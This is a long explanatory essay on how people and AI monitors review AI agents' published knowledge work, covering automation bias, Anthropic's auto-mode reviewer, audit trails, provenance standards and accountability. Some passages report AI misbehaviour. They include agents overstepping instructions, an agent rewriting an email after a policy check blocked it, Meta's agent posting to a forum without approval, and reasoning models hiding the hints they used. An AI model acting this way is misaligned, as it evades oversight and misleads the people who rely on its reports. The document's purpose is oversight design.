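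More than half of the figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, so people had good reason to stay alert. Errors in an office queue are usually rarer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

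Anthropic used this result to justify a product that replaces most such requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and approving a command is a different task from checking an article. Still, the company's usage data show that real users approve 97% of permission requests, which is some reason to think they behave similarly. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone can't show how many users have stopped reading them.

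In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Over roughly the same period, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell.

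Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Also, 28% of reviewers became less approving. The study doesn't prove that its reviewers were getting careless, but it is a good reason for a company to track its own.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts working on tasks that suited their expertise, and the studies that found the bias under similar conditions found a much weaker effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether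 people are accountable for the result. Penney knows refunds and will hear about mistakes, so she should do better than an online worker, though how much better is unknown.

The difficulty of combining human and AI judgment predates agents. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The AI systems in those experiments are now out of date.

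### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that a weak human check can be worse than none. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some called for officials to be free to override a machine, and others required "meaningful" oversight.

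Green starts from evidence that people are poor at judging an algorithm's output. They accept bad advice and override good advice, and explanations can make them trust wrong answers more. He argues that a rule requiring oversight therefore offers little protection, makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and shifts blame from whoever chose the system to whoever was supposed to check it. In his example, police in Detroit arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

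The rules can also contradict themselves. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is not worth having if it is not allowed to change any decision.

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. An official can't look up the answer, so judging a prediction may be harder than making one. Penney can look up the refund period, which makes her task much easier and is the best reason to think that Green's argument applies less strongly to knowledge items. But Beck and colleagues' participants also had the answer in front of them, and they missed most of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to catch.

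Green would still allow human review, but he wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A company could easily adopt the requirement for a written justification with evidence. The retailer would then have to find out how many errors Penney catches before telling anyone that an agent's articles are safe because Penney approves them. Even if Penney caught every error, the retailer would still have to decide whether the agent should be reading customers' complaints at all. Green similarly argues that better oversight of facial recognition could make an unjust system harder to oppose.

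### Evidence, checkpoints and test errors

One reply to Green is that reviewers fail because their tools are bad. Reviewers might do much better if the software showed the evidence for each claim, asked for approval at sensible points and tested them with planted errors. There is some data on all three.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 adults checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the AI's answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

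The three groups were about equally accurate overall, but that conceals a large difference in how many errors they caught. Let *c* be the share of correct answers a group accepted and *d* the share of wrong answers it caught. Then:

Accuracy = 0.7*c* + 0.3*d*

Acceptance = 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.3(2*d* − 1), which gives an estimate of *d* from the published averages.

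| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

The explanation saved time largely by making people more willing to agree. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the same model produced both the answers and the explanations, and its instructions were to justify the answer. A more neutral explanation might do less harm.

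Passages can also miss an exception that the AI's answer left out, because the software chose them for their similarity to that answer. A search based on "Customers have 45 days" might not return the sentence about shop purchases. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the difference was not statistically significant. Penney's screen should therefore show the whole refund clause beside the draft, with the matching words highlighted.

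Showing sources also helped people in other experiments. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. In the lab study reported in *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers could expand a citation step by step, from an excerpt to the evidence behind it. They put in about as much effort as people who could only chat with an AI about the papers, but wrote substantially better corrections of AI-written claims.

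The evidence for a number may be a calculation. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, let readers hover over a number to see how the system had produced it. For example, the system calculated that 31.3% of a shop's visitors had abandoned their carts by subtracting the 36% who had reached the checkout from the 67.3% who had added an item. In two experiments with 90 people each, these explanations made correct claims seem more accurate, and incorrect ones less accurate, than they did without an explanation. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, which is only a step towards catching errors.

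But people have to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to accept an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. According to a summary in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants relied on the evidence throughout the study, but they used it less when they also had an AI explanation, unless the explanation seemed inadequate. This is another reason not to show Penney the agent's argument for its draft.

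The evidence for better-placed checkpoints is weaker. Anthropic's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They clearly pay more attention to plans, though some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste. The retailer could ask Penney to approve the agent's reading of the new terms before it rewrites 12 articles, and then to approve the articles as well. Green also cites studies in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Penney could write down the refund periods she expects before she opens the draft.

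Small details of a checkpoint also affect how many errors reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues made half of their participants enter the right number for any figure they marked as wrong. These participants let more errors through, presumably because rejecting a figure had become more work. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. If missed errors harm the retailer more than needless rejections do, Penney should be able to reject a draft without rewriting it.

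On present evidence, planted errors are more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, and the two groups performed about equally well afterwards. The experiment tested first impressions, so a reviewer might still improve if she learned exactly what she had missed. The retailer could occasionally put a false draft in Penney's queue and count how many she catches, provided the software never publishes one she approves. Anthropic's test had the same safeguard, since approving the dangerous command never ran it.

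The reply to Green is partly right. Showing people the source seems to help, but adding a persuasive explanation can undo the benefit. Even with the best support in Irons and colleagues' study, people missed about a fifth of the errors. The retailer shouldn't let an agent publish things it would otherwise consider too risky just because someone reviews them.

### A second AI as reviewer

Anthropic gave its automated check the same dangerous commands it had given the human testers. The check blocked 89% of them and performed as well late in a session as at the start.

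Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer, itself a Claude model, that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic showed it both, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped their instructions.

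An AI reviewer of articles can't work quite like this, because it has to read the sources to tell whether the agent looked up a refund period or made it up. The retailer could give the reviewer the draft and the terms of sale but withhold the agent's reasons. Customers' tickets would remain a risk, since an instruction planted in one could mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

The AI reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For KB-214, a comparable mistake would be to notice that a draft extends the shop limit but assume that the September revision allowed it. Anthropic does not consider the AI reviewer a replacement for careful human review where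 the stakes are high, and most of the human testers it outperformed were not careful.

Using both kinds of reviewer helps only if each catches what the other misses. The published totals from Anthropic's test show how often this happened:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| AI blocked | 137 | 800 |
| AI allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the AI blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding human review therefore raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the AI's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the AI allowed, rather than 6. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands were hard for both the testers and the AI to catch.

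Two language models may well overlap more than a model and a person do. The probability that an error gets past both is:

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose the writing agent drops an exception in 5% of drafts, and an AI reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the reviewer is no worse at spotting dropped exceptions than other errors, 0.5% of drafts will pass review with an exception missing. If it shares the writing agent's tendency to treat exceptions as clutter and misses 60% of them, 3% will. These rates are made up, but the study of papers on microbes and cancer found that models tend to leave out the same things.

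A reviewer may be less likely to miss the same errors as the writer if it is a model from another company, or if it lists the conditions in the terms of sale before it sees the draft. Nobody appears to have measured how much either change helps with published articles.

### Reviewers who no longer know the subject

As agents and AI reviewers take over routine cases, people see fewer and harder ones. Anthropic's system, for example, resumes asking the user for approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Green draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which argued that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. People also end up supervising a system that the organization adopted because it outperformed them.

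There is some evidence from medicine that using AI can weaken people's ability to find problems without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centers that had begun using AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so other changes at the centers may have contributed to the drop. It also concerned a visual skill, and there seems to be no similar study of people who review an organization's knowledge.

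Penney has handled refunds for years, so she knows why online orders and shop purchases have different limits. Her successor may have done little except approve drafts, and could still spot a mistyped number but might struggle with errors that require understanding the rules. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught errors of that kind only 31% of the time.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody approves too many of an agent's submissions. This could reduce habituation, but it also passes drafts to people who know less about the subject. The retailer could rotate reviewers among staff who still handle refund disputes themselves, and have each occasionally write an article without the agent. Writing an article would take longer than approving a draft, but it would keep them in practice and show Penney who could replace her.

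## What records make an agent's knowledge work auditable?

A customer collected an online order from a shop and asked for a refund on day 40. The retailer's agent then drafted version 9 of KB-214, which added one sentence: "Online orders collected from a shop: 30 days from collection." Ruth Penney approved the draft. The added sentence is wrong. The terms of sale define an online order as any order placed on the website, wherever the customer picks it up, so these customers have 45 days.

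To find out how the mistake got in and who has acted on it, the retailer needs records that it started keeping before anything went wrong. An auditor should be able to answer these questions:

- What did the agent read, and in which version?
- Under whose authority did it act?
- Which model and instructions did it use?
- What did it change?
- Who approved the change?
- Who has relied on it since?

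Ordinary software logs record little of what an auditor needs to know. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra give the example of an insurer whose assistant told a claims officer that some damage was covered. The engineers' log shows that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, but it doesn't show which policy document the assistant retrieved or whether the text it received included the exclusion clause.

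*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however much else the log contains. If the retailer's log shows that Penney approved something on November 19 but not which text, nobody can tell whether she approved this sentence. Auditors also need records of failed attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether it passed the first time or was an attempt to get around the policy. Better records need not slow an agent down much. In the paper's test, checking each action before it ran and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

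Auditing an agent's knowledge work involves two kinds of record, provenance and an audit trail. Provenance records where an item came from and what people or software did to it. An audit trail records everything the agent did in chronological order, including work that never reached an article. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the trail should be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected.

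### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013) is a general model of provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. It describes the history of anything using three types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, so versions 8 and 9 of KB-214 are separate entities. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. This meaning of "agent" is broader than the usual one in AI because it includes Penney and the retailer as well as the software.

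Named relations connect the three types:

| PROV relation | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| used | The drafting job used version 8 and a summary of the terms of sale |
| wasGeneratedBy | The job produced version 9 |
| wasDerivedFrom | Version 9 builds on version 8 |
| wasAssociatedWith | The support-knowledge agent carried out the job |
| wasAttributedTo | Version 9 is the agent's text |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The agent worked for Ruth Penney |

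The last relation doesn't let Penney off, because whoever delegates work under PROV keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

Anyone with such a record can follow the relations from a result back to its origins. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), for example, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart traces it to a government dataset and to the man who compiled the chart for a chart company.

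W3C's PROV standard distinguishes using a source from deriving something from it, so a log showing that the agent opened the terms of sale would not prove that its sentence came from them. PROV also has no direct way to record that a source supports or contradicts a claim, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes, because that requires comparing what the two texts mean. The retailer's provenance record could therefore be accurate and complete even if the sentence is false.

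PROV predates today's large language models and has no terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It records each tool use as an activity. If the tool calls a language model, that call is recorded as another activity, linked to the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. These records are in the same graph as the ordinary documents and results, so an investigator can trace what a prompt led to. Developers mark each tool with one line of code and route model calls through a wrapper, and the software captures the data automatically.

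The intended use is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent chooses settings for each layer, and each choice informs the next, so one bad decision could spoil the rest of the part. An investigator can search backwards from a faulty decision to the prompt and sensor readings, and forwards to the layers it affected. Souza and colleagues demonstrated five such searches on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They call the evaluation preliminary, and it doesn't measure whether the record misses anything.

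### A version number for the whole system

Even a complete provenance graph is hard to interpret if nobody knows how the retailer had set up the agent on November 18. The agent's behavior depends on its model, instructions, tools and list of approved sources, which different people may change on different days.

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) applies an old software engineering practice to agent systems. Every configurable part of the system becomes a numbered item, and each change to an item creates a new, permanent revision instead of overwriting the old one. A "release baseline" then lists the exact revision of every item in use. For the retailer, baseline 41 might combine a particular model, revision 17 of the instructions, revision 9 of the source list and revision 4 of the article template. Every job records its baseline number, and nothing that happens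 during a job alters the baseline, so the retailer can look up the November setup months later.

ACM also identifies what a change might affect. Suppose the retailer revises its source list. The drafting agent depends on the list, and the shop-briefing agent depends on the drafting agent, so both need another review.

Quessadda-Vial evaluated ACM only in controlled tests. A prototype handled 27 scenarios in each of three common frameworks for building agents, and every final result matched the specification. Quessadda-Vial also wrote the scenarios and expected answers, and refined the rules after two scenarios exposed inconsistencies, so the results are evidence that the software follows its own rules. In a separate comparison on a system of 13 items, a change affected nine items. ACM found all nine, while checking only direct dependents found six. Quessadda-Vial did not test ACM in a working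 company or measure whether it saved people time.

A baseline also can't record what the retailer doesn't know. If the model's provider updates the model without changing its name, baseline 41 looks the same but the agent may behave differently. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of test questions on a schedule to detect such changes.

### When it was true and when the store recorded it

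The limit for online orders rose to 45 days on September 1, but KB-214 didn't include the change until October 14. Suppose a customer received a kettle on September 3 and asked for a refund on October 8, day 35. The chat agent refused, quoting a 30-day limit. When she complains in December, someone has to work out what she was entitled to on October 8 and what information the chat agent got from the store that day.

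The answers are 45 days, which settles her refund, and 30 days, which shows that the chat agent repeated the article correctly. A store that keeps only one date per fact gets one of these answers wrong. If that date is October 14, the refusal looks justified. If it is September 1, the chat agent appears to have ignored its instructions.

Each fact needs a record of the period in which it was true and the period in which the store held it. Database engineers call these valid time and transaction time.

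| Limit for online orders | True from | True until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | January 1, 2024 | No end date | January 1, 2024 | October 14 |
| 30 days | January 1, 2024 | August 31 | October 14 | Still current |
| 45 days | September 1 | No end date | October 14 | Still current |

On October 14 the store marked the first row as withdrawn, without deleting it, and added the other two. To learn what the chat agent could have known on October 8, an auditor looks for rows that had been recorded by then and not yet withdrawn, which leaves only the first. To learn what was true on October 8, the auditor looks at the rows that still have not been withdrawn and uses the third, which applies to that day.

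PROV can record when someone created or used a version, but the retailer has to add the period in which the rule applied. A person should check that period against the terms, since an agent may confuse the date of a document with the date a rule took effect. Software should set the recording date, and nobody should be able to change it. Otherwise someone could backdate the correction and make it look as though the store had been right all along.

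### The record for version 9

The table gives the complete record for the faulty version of KB-214, as it stood on December 3.

| Subject | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Job 5512, November 18, prompted by ticket 88213 (ordered online, collected from a shop, refund requested on day 40) | Ticket system |
| Sources read | Ticket 88213; KB-214, version 8; summary S-12 of the terms of sale, version 1 | Gateway |
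| Authority | Support-knowledge agent, for Ruth Penney; may read tickets and policies and submit drafts | Authorization server |
| Configuration | Baseline 41 | Configuration register |
| Change | Added "Online orders collected from a shop: 30 days from collection"; hash of the full text | Knowledge store |
| Dates | True from September 1; recorded November 19 | Knowledge store |
| Stated reason | "The summary groups shop collections with shop purchases." | Agent |
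| Automatic checks | Citation opens; no conflict with approved articles | Promotion service |
| Approval | Ruth Penney, November 19, for the text with that hash; screen showed the draft beside S-12 | Promotion service |
| Staff readers | 11 support staff opened version 9 | Knowledge store |
| Customers | Chat agent quoted the new sentence to 23 customers; public page had 310 visits | Chat log; web server |
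| Other agents | Shop-briefing agent copied the sentence into a briefing that 6 shop managers opened | Gateway; knowledge store |

Penney starts with the false sentence and works backwards:

1. Version 8 doesn't contain the sentence, so job 5512 introduced it.
2. The job had three sources. The ticket gives no limit, and version 8 doesn't mention collections. Summary S-12 says "shop purchases and collections: 30 days."
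3. S-12 has its own record. Another agent wrote it on September 2 from the terms of sale. The terms contain the definition of an online order, and the summary leaves it out.
4. According to the gateway, job 5512 never opened the terms themselves. Revision 9 of the source list, part of baseline 41, allowed agents to use a summary instead.

The error therefore began in the summary. The agent could have invented the same rule independently, but the close match in wording makes this unlikely. The record also helps explain Penney's approval, since the screen gave her the summary to compare with the draft, and the two agreed.

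She then works forwards from version 9. The retailer can write to the 23 customers who heard the wrong limit from the chat agent and reopen any refunds they were refused. It can also correct the briefing and tell the staff and managers who opened it. It can't identify the visitors to the public page, so it has to post a notice there. It also has to delete the sentence from any notes the chat agent saved.

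Penney searches from the summary, S-12, and finds that an agent also used it for an article on exchanges and an email sent to 140 customers. Both contain the same mistake, and a search from KB-214 would have missed them. She withdraws the summary, changes the source list so that agents must read the terms, and on December 3 approves version 10, which gives these customers 45 days, effective September 1. Version 9 stays on file as a record of what the store held from November 19 to December 3, although it was never correct.

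### Who should write the record

The right-hand column of that table matters as much as the middle one. If the agent's own software had written every row, Penney would have had to rely on that software alone to know which sources the agent opened.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the software that drives the agent writes the record. Such records can mislead even when no one intends it. When a model requested several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected the request and saved neither the request nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this and a similar fault left gaps in the records of 19, though each record still looked complete.

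A tamper-proof log can still contain false entries. In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so later edits can be detected. Dai and colleagues had a coding agent keep its log in a hash chain and made it omit or invent text as it wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody changed the false entries after they were written.

Careful reading often misses altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and mixed the altered versions with the originals. The AI reader that best told the two apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

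Checking against a second record worked much better. The test environment kept its own log of what passed between the agent's software and the model, and a program compared the two records. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These rates may not carry over to an office, because the runs were coding tasks and the researchers chose the alterations. Keeping a second record should still help there, and the retailer can do so by having the gateway log what the agent reads.

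*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) turns this into a method for checking companies' claims about their agents. Suppose the retailer claims that Penney approves every change to its refund articles. Before anyone looks at the logs, the retailer and the auditor agree on which version of the policy applies, which period and articles the claim covers, which records count, who writes them, and what would settle the claim. The audit can then reach one of three verdicts.

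One published change without an approval contradicts the claim, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the auditor also needs evidence that the records include every change. A list of published texts from the web server would help, since the agent doesn't write it. If the retailer has lost the approval log for the hour in question, the claim is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures and hash chains on the agent's own log are never enough to support such a claim. The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate. They illustrate the method with an invented case and have not tested it.

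Even a perfect set of records can't show what Penney understood when she approved a text, though it can show the exact text she approved.

### Reasons and reruns

An obvious way to find out why the agent wrote the sentence is to read its explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log agents' reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. One of Souza and colleagues' searches, meant to find the reasoning behind a decision, returns the model's response.

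But a stated reason is also text the model generated, and it may not describe what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into test questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, and newer ones may mention such hints more often. Software can log which passages a model received, but it has to infer how much each one affected the answer. The explanation in the audit record is therefore a useful lead, which Penney confirmed from the gateway's log and the summary's history.

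Running the job again seems more objective. The trouble is that the same request can produce a different result. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness turned off, the way a provider's servers group requests can change the output. If Penney reran job 5512 with the same sources and baseline, the agent might write "45 days." That wouldn't show that it wrote something else in November. Nor would many correct reruns clear the setup. If the agent makes the mistake in 10% of runs, the probability that 20 reruns all come out right is

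0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Reruns are more useful as an experiment. Penney could run the job 20 times with the summary and 20 times with the full terms. If the false sentence appeared 14 times in the first group and never in the second, she would have good evidence that the summary causes this kind of error, better than any explanation the agent gave.

### Does an auditable agent have to repeat itself?

Some critics in knowledge management think this variability rules agents out of work that auditors will check. The KMWorld column on the "deterministic delusion" argues that an agent given the same task 100 times might reach 100 different conclusions, which it calls a nightmare for compliance and auditability. It says most business activity consists of following rules to a predictable answer. In response to the objection that people's work varies too, it argues that payroll and regulatory filings still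 can't vary by mood. The column gives no measurements of how much agents' conclusions actually differ.

An audit requires a faithful record of what happened, but it doesn't require repeating the work. An auditor who suspects a false invoice checks the invoice, the approval and the ledger rather than asking the clerk to process it again. Quessadda-Vial makes a similar distinction for agents. Given the same recorded configuration, policies, evidence and events, ACM reaches the same verdict, even if the model would now write something different. In the study's nine tests of how changes spread through a system, five repetitions of each gave identical results.

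This answers the objection about auditability, but not the one about consistency. If two customers ask the same question on the same day and the chat agent tells one 30 days and the other 45, a perfect record documents the unfairness but doesn't prevent it. Where the answer must always be the same, ordinary code should look up the limit and leave the model to word the reply. The column similarly advises buyers to find out which parts of a product are deterministic and which are probabilistic. Some variation is acceptable in drafting an article, because a person approves one fixed text and everyone reads that version.

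### Too much to keep and too much to read

The record for version 9 contains a customer's ticket, the names of the staff who read the article and when Penney approved it. Keeping a full record of every job soon creates a large new collection of personal data. Privacy laws generally require a reason for keeping such data and an end date. A customer may also ask the retailer to delete her ticket while an auditor still wants to see it.

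Darapaneni and colleagues propose a compromise in which the log keeps the structure of each job, such as which passage the agent retrieved and when, with a hash in place of the text. The log keeps the text itself only if the output became a record or the system blocked it or sent it for review. The company keeps the structure for as long as the law requires and deletes the text sooner. Engineers see only performance data, auditors see everything, and the system records who reads the logs. Darapaneni and colleagues warn against the common alternative, in which a company logs everything for debugging, never deletes it and then has to hand it over in a lawsuit.

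If the retailer deletes ticket 88213, its hash can still confirm a copy that someone else produces, but nobody can recover the ticket's text from the hash. A hash of something short, such as a phone number, gives little protection, because a computer can try every possible number until one matches. The retailer should keep personal text outside any hash chain, so that deleting it doesn't break the chain.

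The volume of records is also a problem. If the agent makes 400 changes a month and each leaves 60 log entries, reading all 24,000 entries at ten seconds each would take about 67 hours, not counting the chat agent's conversations. Software therefore has to do most of the reading. Every night, a program could compare the hash of each published article with the list of approvals and report any mismatch to Penney.

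Checks like these would not have caught version 9, because it had a valid approval, a working citation and no conflict with another article. Someone should therefore also trace a few randomly chosen jobs back to their original sources each month.

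## Who answers for what an agent publishes?

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze it. Only the engineer was supposed to see the result, but the agent posted its answer on the forum without asking for approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to access. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

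The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. Meta confirmed it and said that nobody had mishandled user data. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) quotes Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton as saying that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question." Clayton added that a disclaimer identified the answer as a bot's and that the engineer who acted on it could have prevented the incident by knowing better or doing other checks.

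Some later accounts get this wrong. SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error* claims that the agent itself bypassed the access controls. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-generated summary, leaves out the employee who followed the advice. Because the agent only posted, Meta needs to control what it can post, rather than keep it out of the access systems as it would if the agent had changed the settings itself.

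| Party | Reason to hold it responsible | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who used the agent | Set it to work on the question | Never approved the post |
| Employee who followed the advice | Trusted a bot's answer without enough checking | Didn't write the advice or put it on the forum |
| Team that runs the agent | Let it post without approval | Didn't act on the answer |
| Team that runs the access controls | One employee's mistake exposed sensitive data | Had no part in the advice |
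| Developer of the language model | The model produced a wrong answer | Didn't decide where the answer would appear |
| Meta | Chose to use the agent and employed the people involved | Doesn't identify who has to change what |
| The agent | Wrote and posted the answer | Can't pay compensation or lose its job |

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Several parties contributed, and each can truthfully point to another. Clayton pointed to the employee who acted, but Meta could also have prevented the incident by requiring approval for every post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists the agent alongside Meta as an alleged deployer.

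The problem may extend beyond one internal tool. In November, BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that unprompted actions by Muse, Meta's consumer agent, had made employees worry that it was exposing private data.

### Accountability, responsibility, liability and traceability

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a person or body that can question the explanation and impose consequences. In a 2007 paper, the political scientist Mark Bovens calls this person or body a "forum". A forum might be a manager, a court or a regulator.

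The retailer's faulty article, version 9 of KB-214, shows how accountability differs from three related ideas. The retailer had traceability, the ability to follow an error to its origin, because its records led to a summary that left out a definition. But a summary can't be held accountable, and tracing the error to it didn't oblige anyone to act.

Responsibility has two common meanings. One is having a duty, as with Ruth Penney, whose job is to keep KB-214 accurate. The other is having contributed to a bad result. Marta Keane, who manages the support software, shares responsibility in the second sense because she approved the rule that let agents read summaries instead of the terms of sale.

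Liability is a legal duty to do something, such as pay compensation or stop a practice. A customer who lost money because of the error would normally claim against the retailer, not against Penney or Keane. Penney is accountable for the error if her manager can ask how it happened, reject a poor explanation and, say, give the article to someone else.

### Delegating to software

Economists have a standard theory of what happens when one party acts for another. In principal-agent theory, a principal gives an agent some power to decide on the principal's behalf. (An "agent" here is usually a person or a firm.) The agent may want something different from the principal and usually knows more about what it is doing. In their 1976 paper on the theory, Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of this arrangement into three parts:

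Agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends on checking the agent, and bonding is what the agent spends on showing it can be trusted. Residual loss is the harm that remains. For KB-214, Penney's reviews are monitoring, the citations the agent must supply work somewhat like bonding, and the errors that still reach customers are residual loss.

The part about unequal information fits software well, since the retailer's agent has processed 46 tickets that Penney hasn't read. The part about incentives doesn't fit, because the retailer can't offer the agent a bonus or threaten to fire it. The retailer has to rely more on monitoring and limited permissions, and direct its incentives at the people and companies that can change how the agent behaves.

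Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping adapted the idea of delegation to software in a 2021 article in *MIS Quarterly*. They argued that researchers should stop treating all software as a passive tool, because some systems now take over rights and responsibilities for carrying out tasks. In their framework, what gets delegated depends on the abilities, goals and roles of both the person and the software. Someone has to appraise these, distribute the work and coordinate it.

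In this framework, software can also delegate to people. The retailer's agent passes a draft to Penney, whose job includes checking it. At Meta, the engineer delegated an analysis to an agent, which posted the result and in effect passed the job of checking it to everyone who read the forum, though none of them had agreed to do it. A system can take over work but can't be accountable for it, so an organization has to decide separately who remains accountable.

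### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a learning machine will do, it is unfair to blame either of them, and the machine can't take the blame itself.

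The usual reply is that people still control the earlier decisions. Keane couldn't predict the sentence in version 9, but she could have predicted that agents reading summaries would sometimes miss a definition. This is a good reason to hold her accountable, since she can explain her decision and change it, but it is a weaker basis for blame. An organization can do everything reasonably expected of it and still publish an error. It may then owe a customer money even though nobody did anything wrong.

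Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite mistake, which she called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

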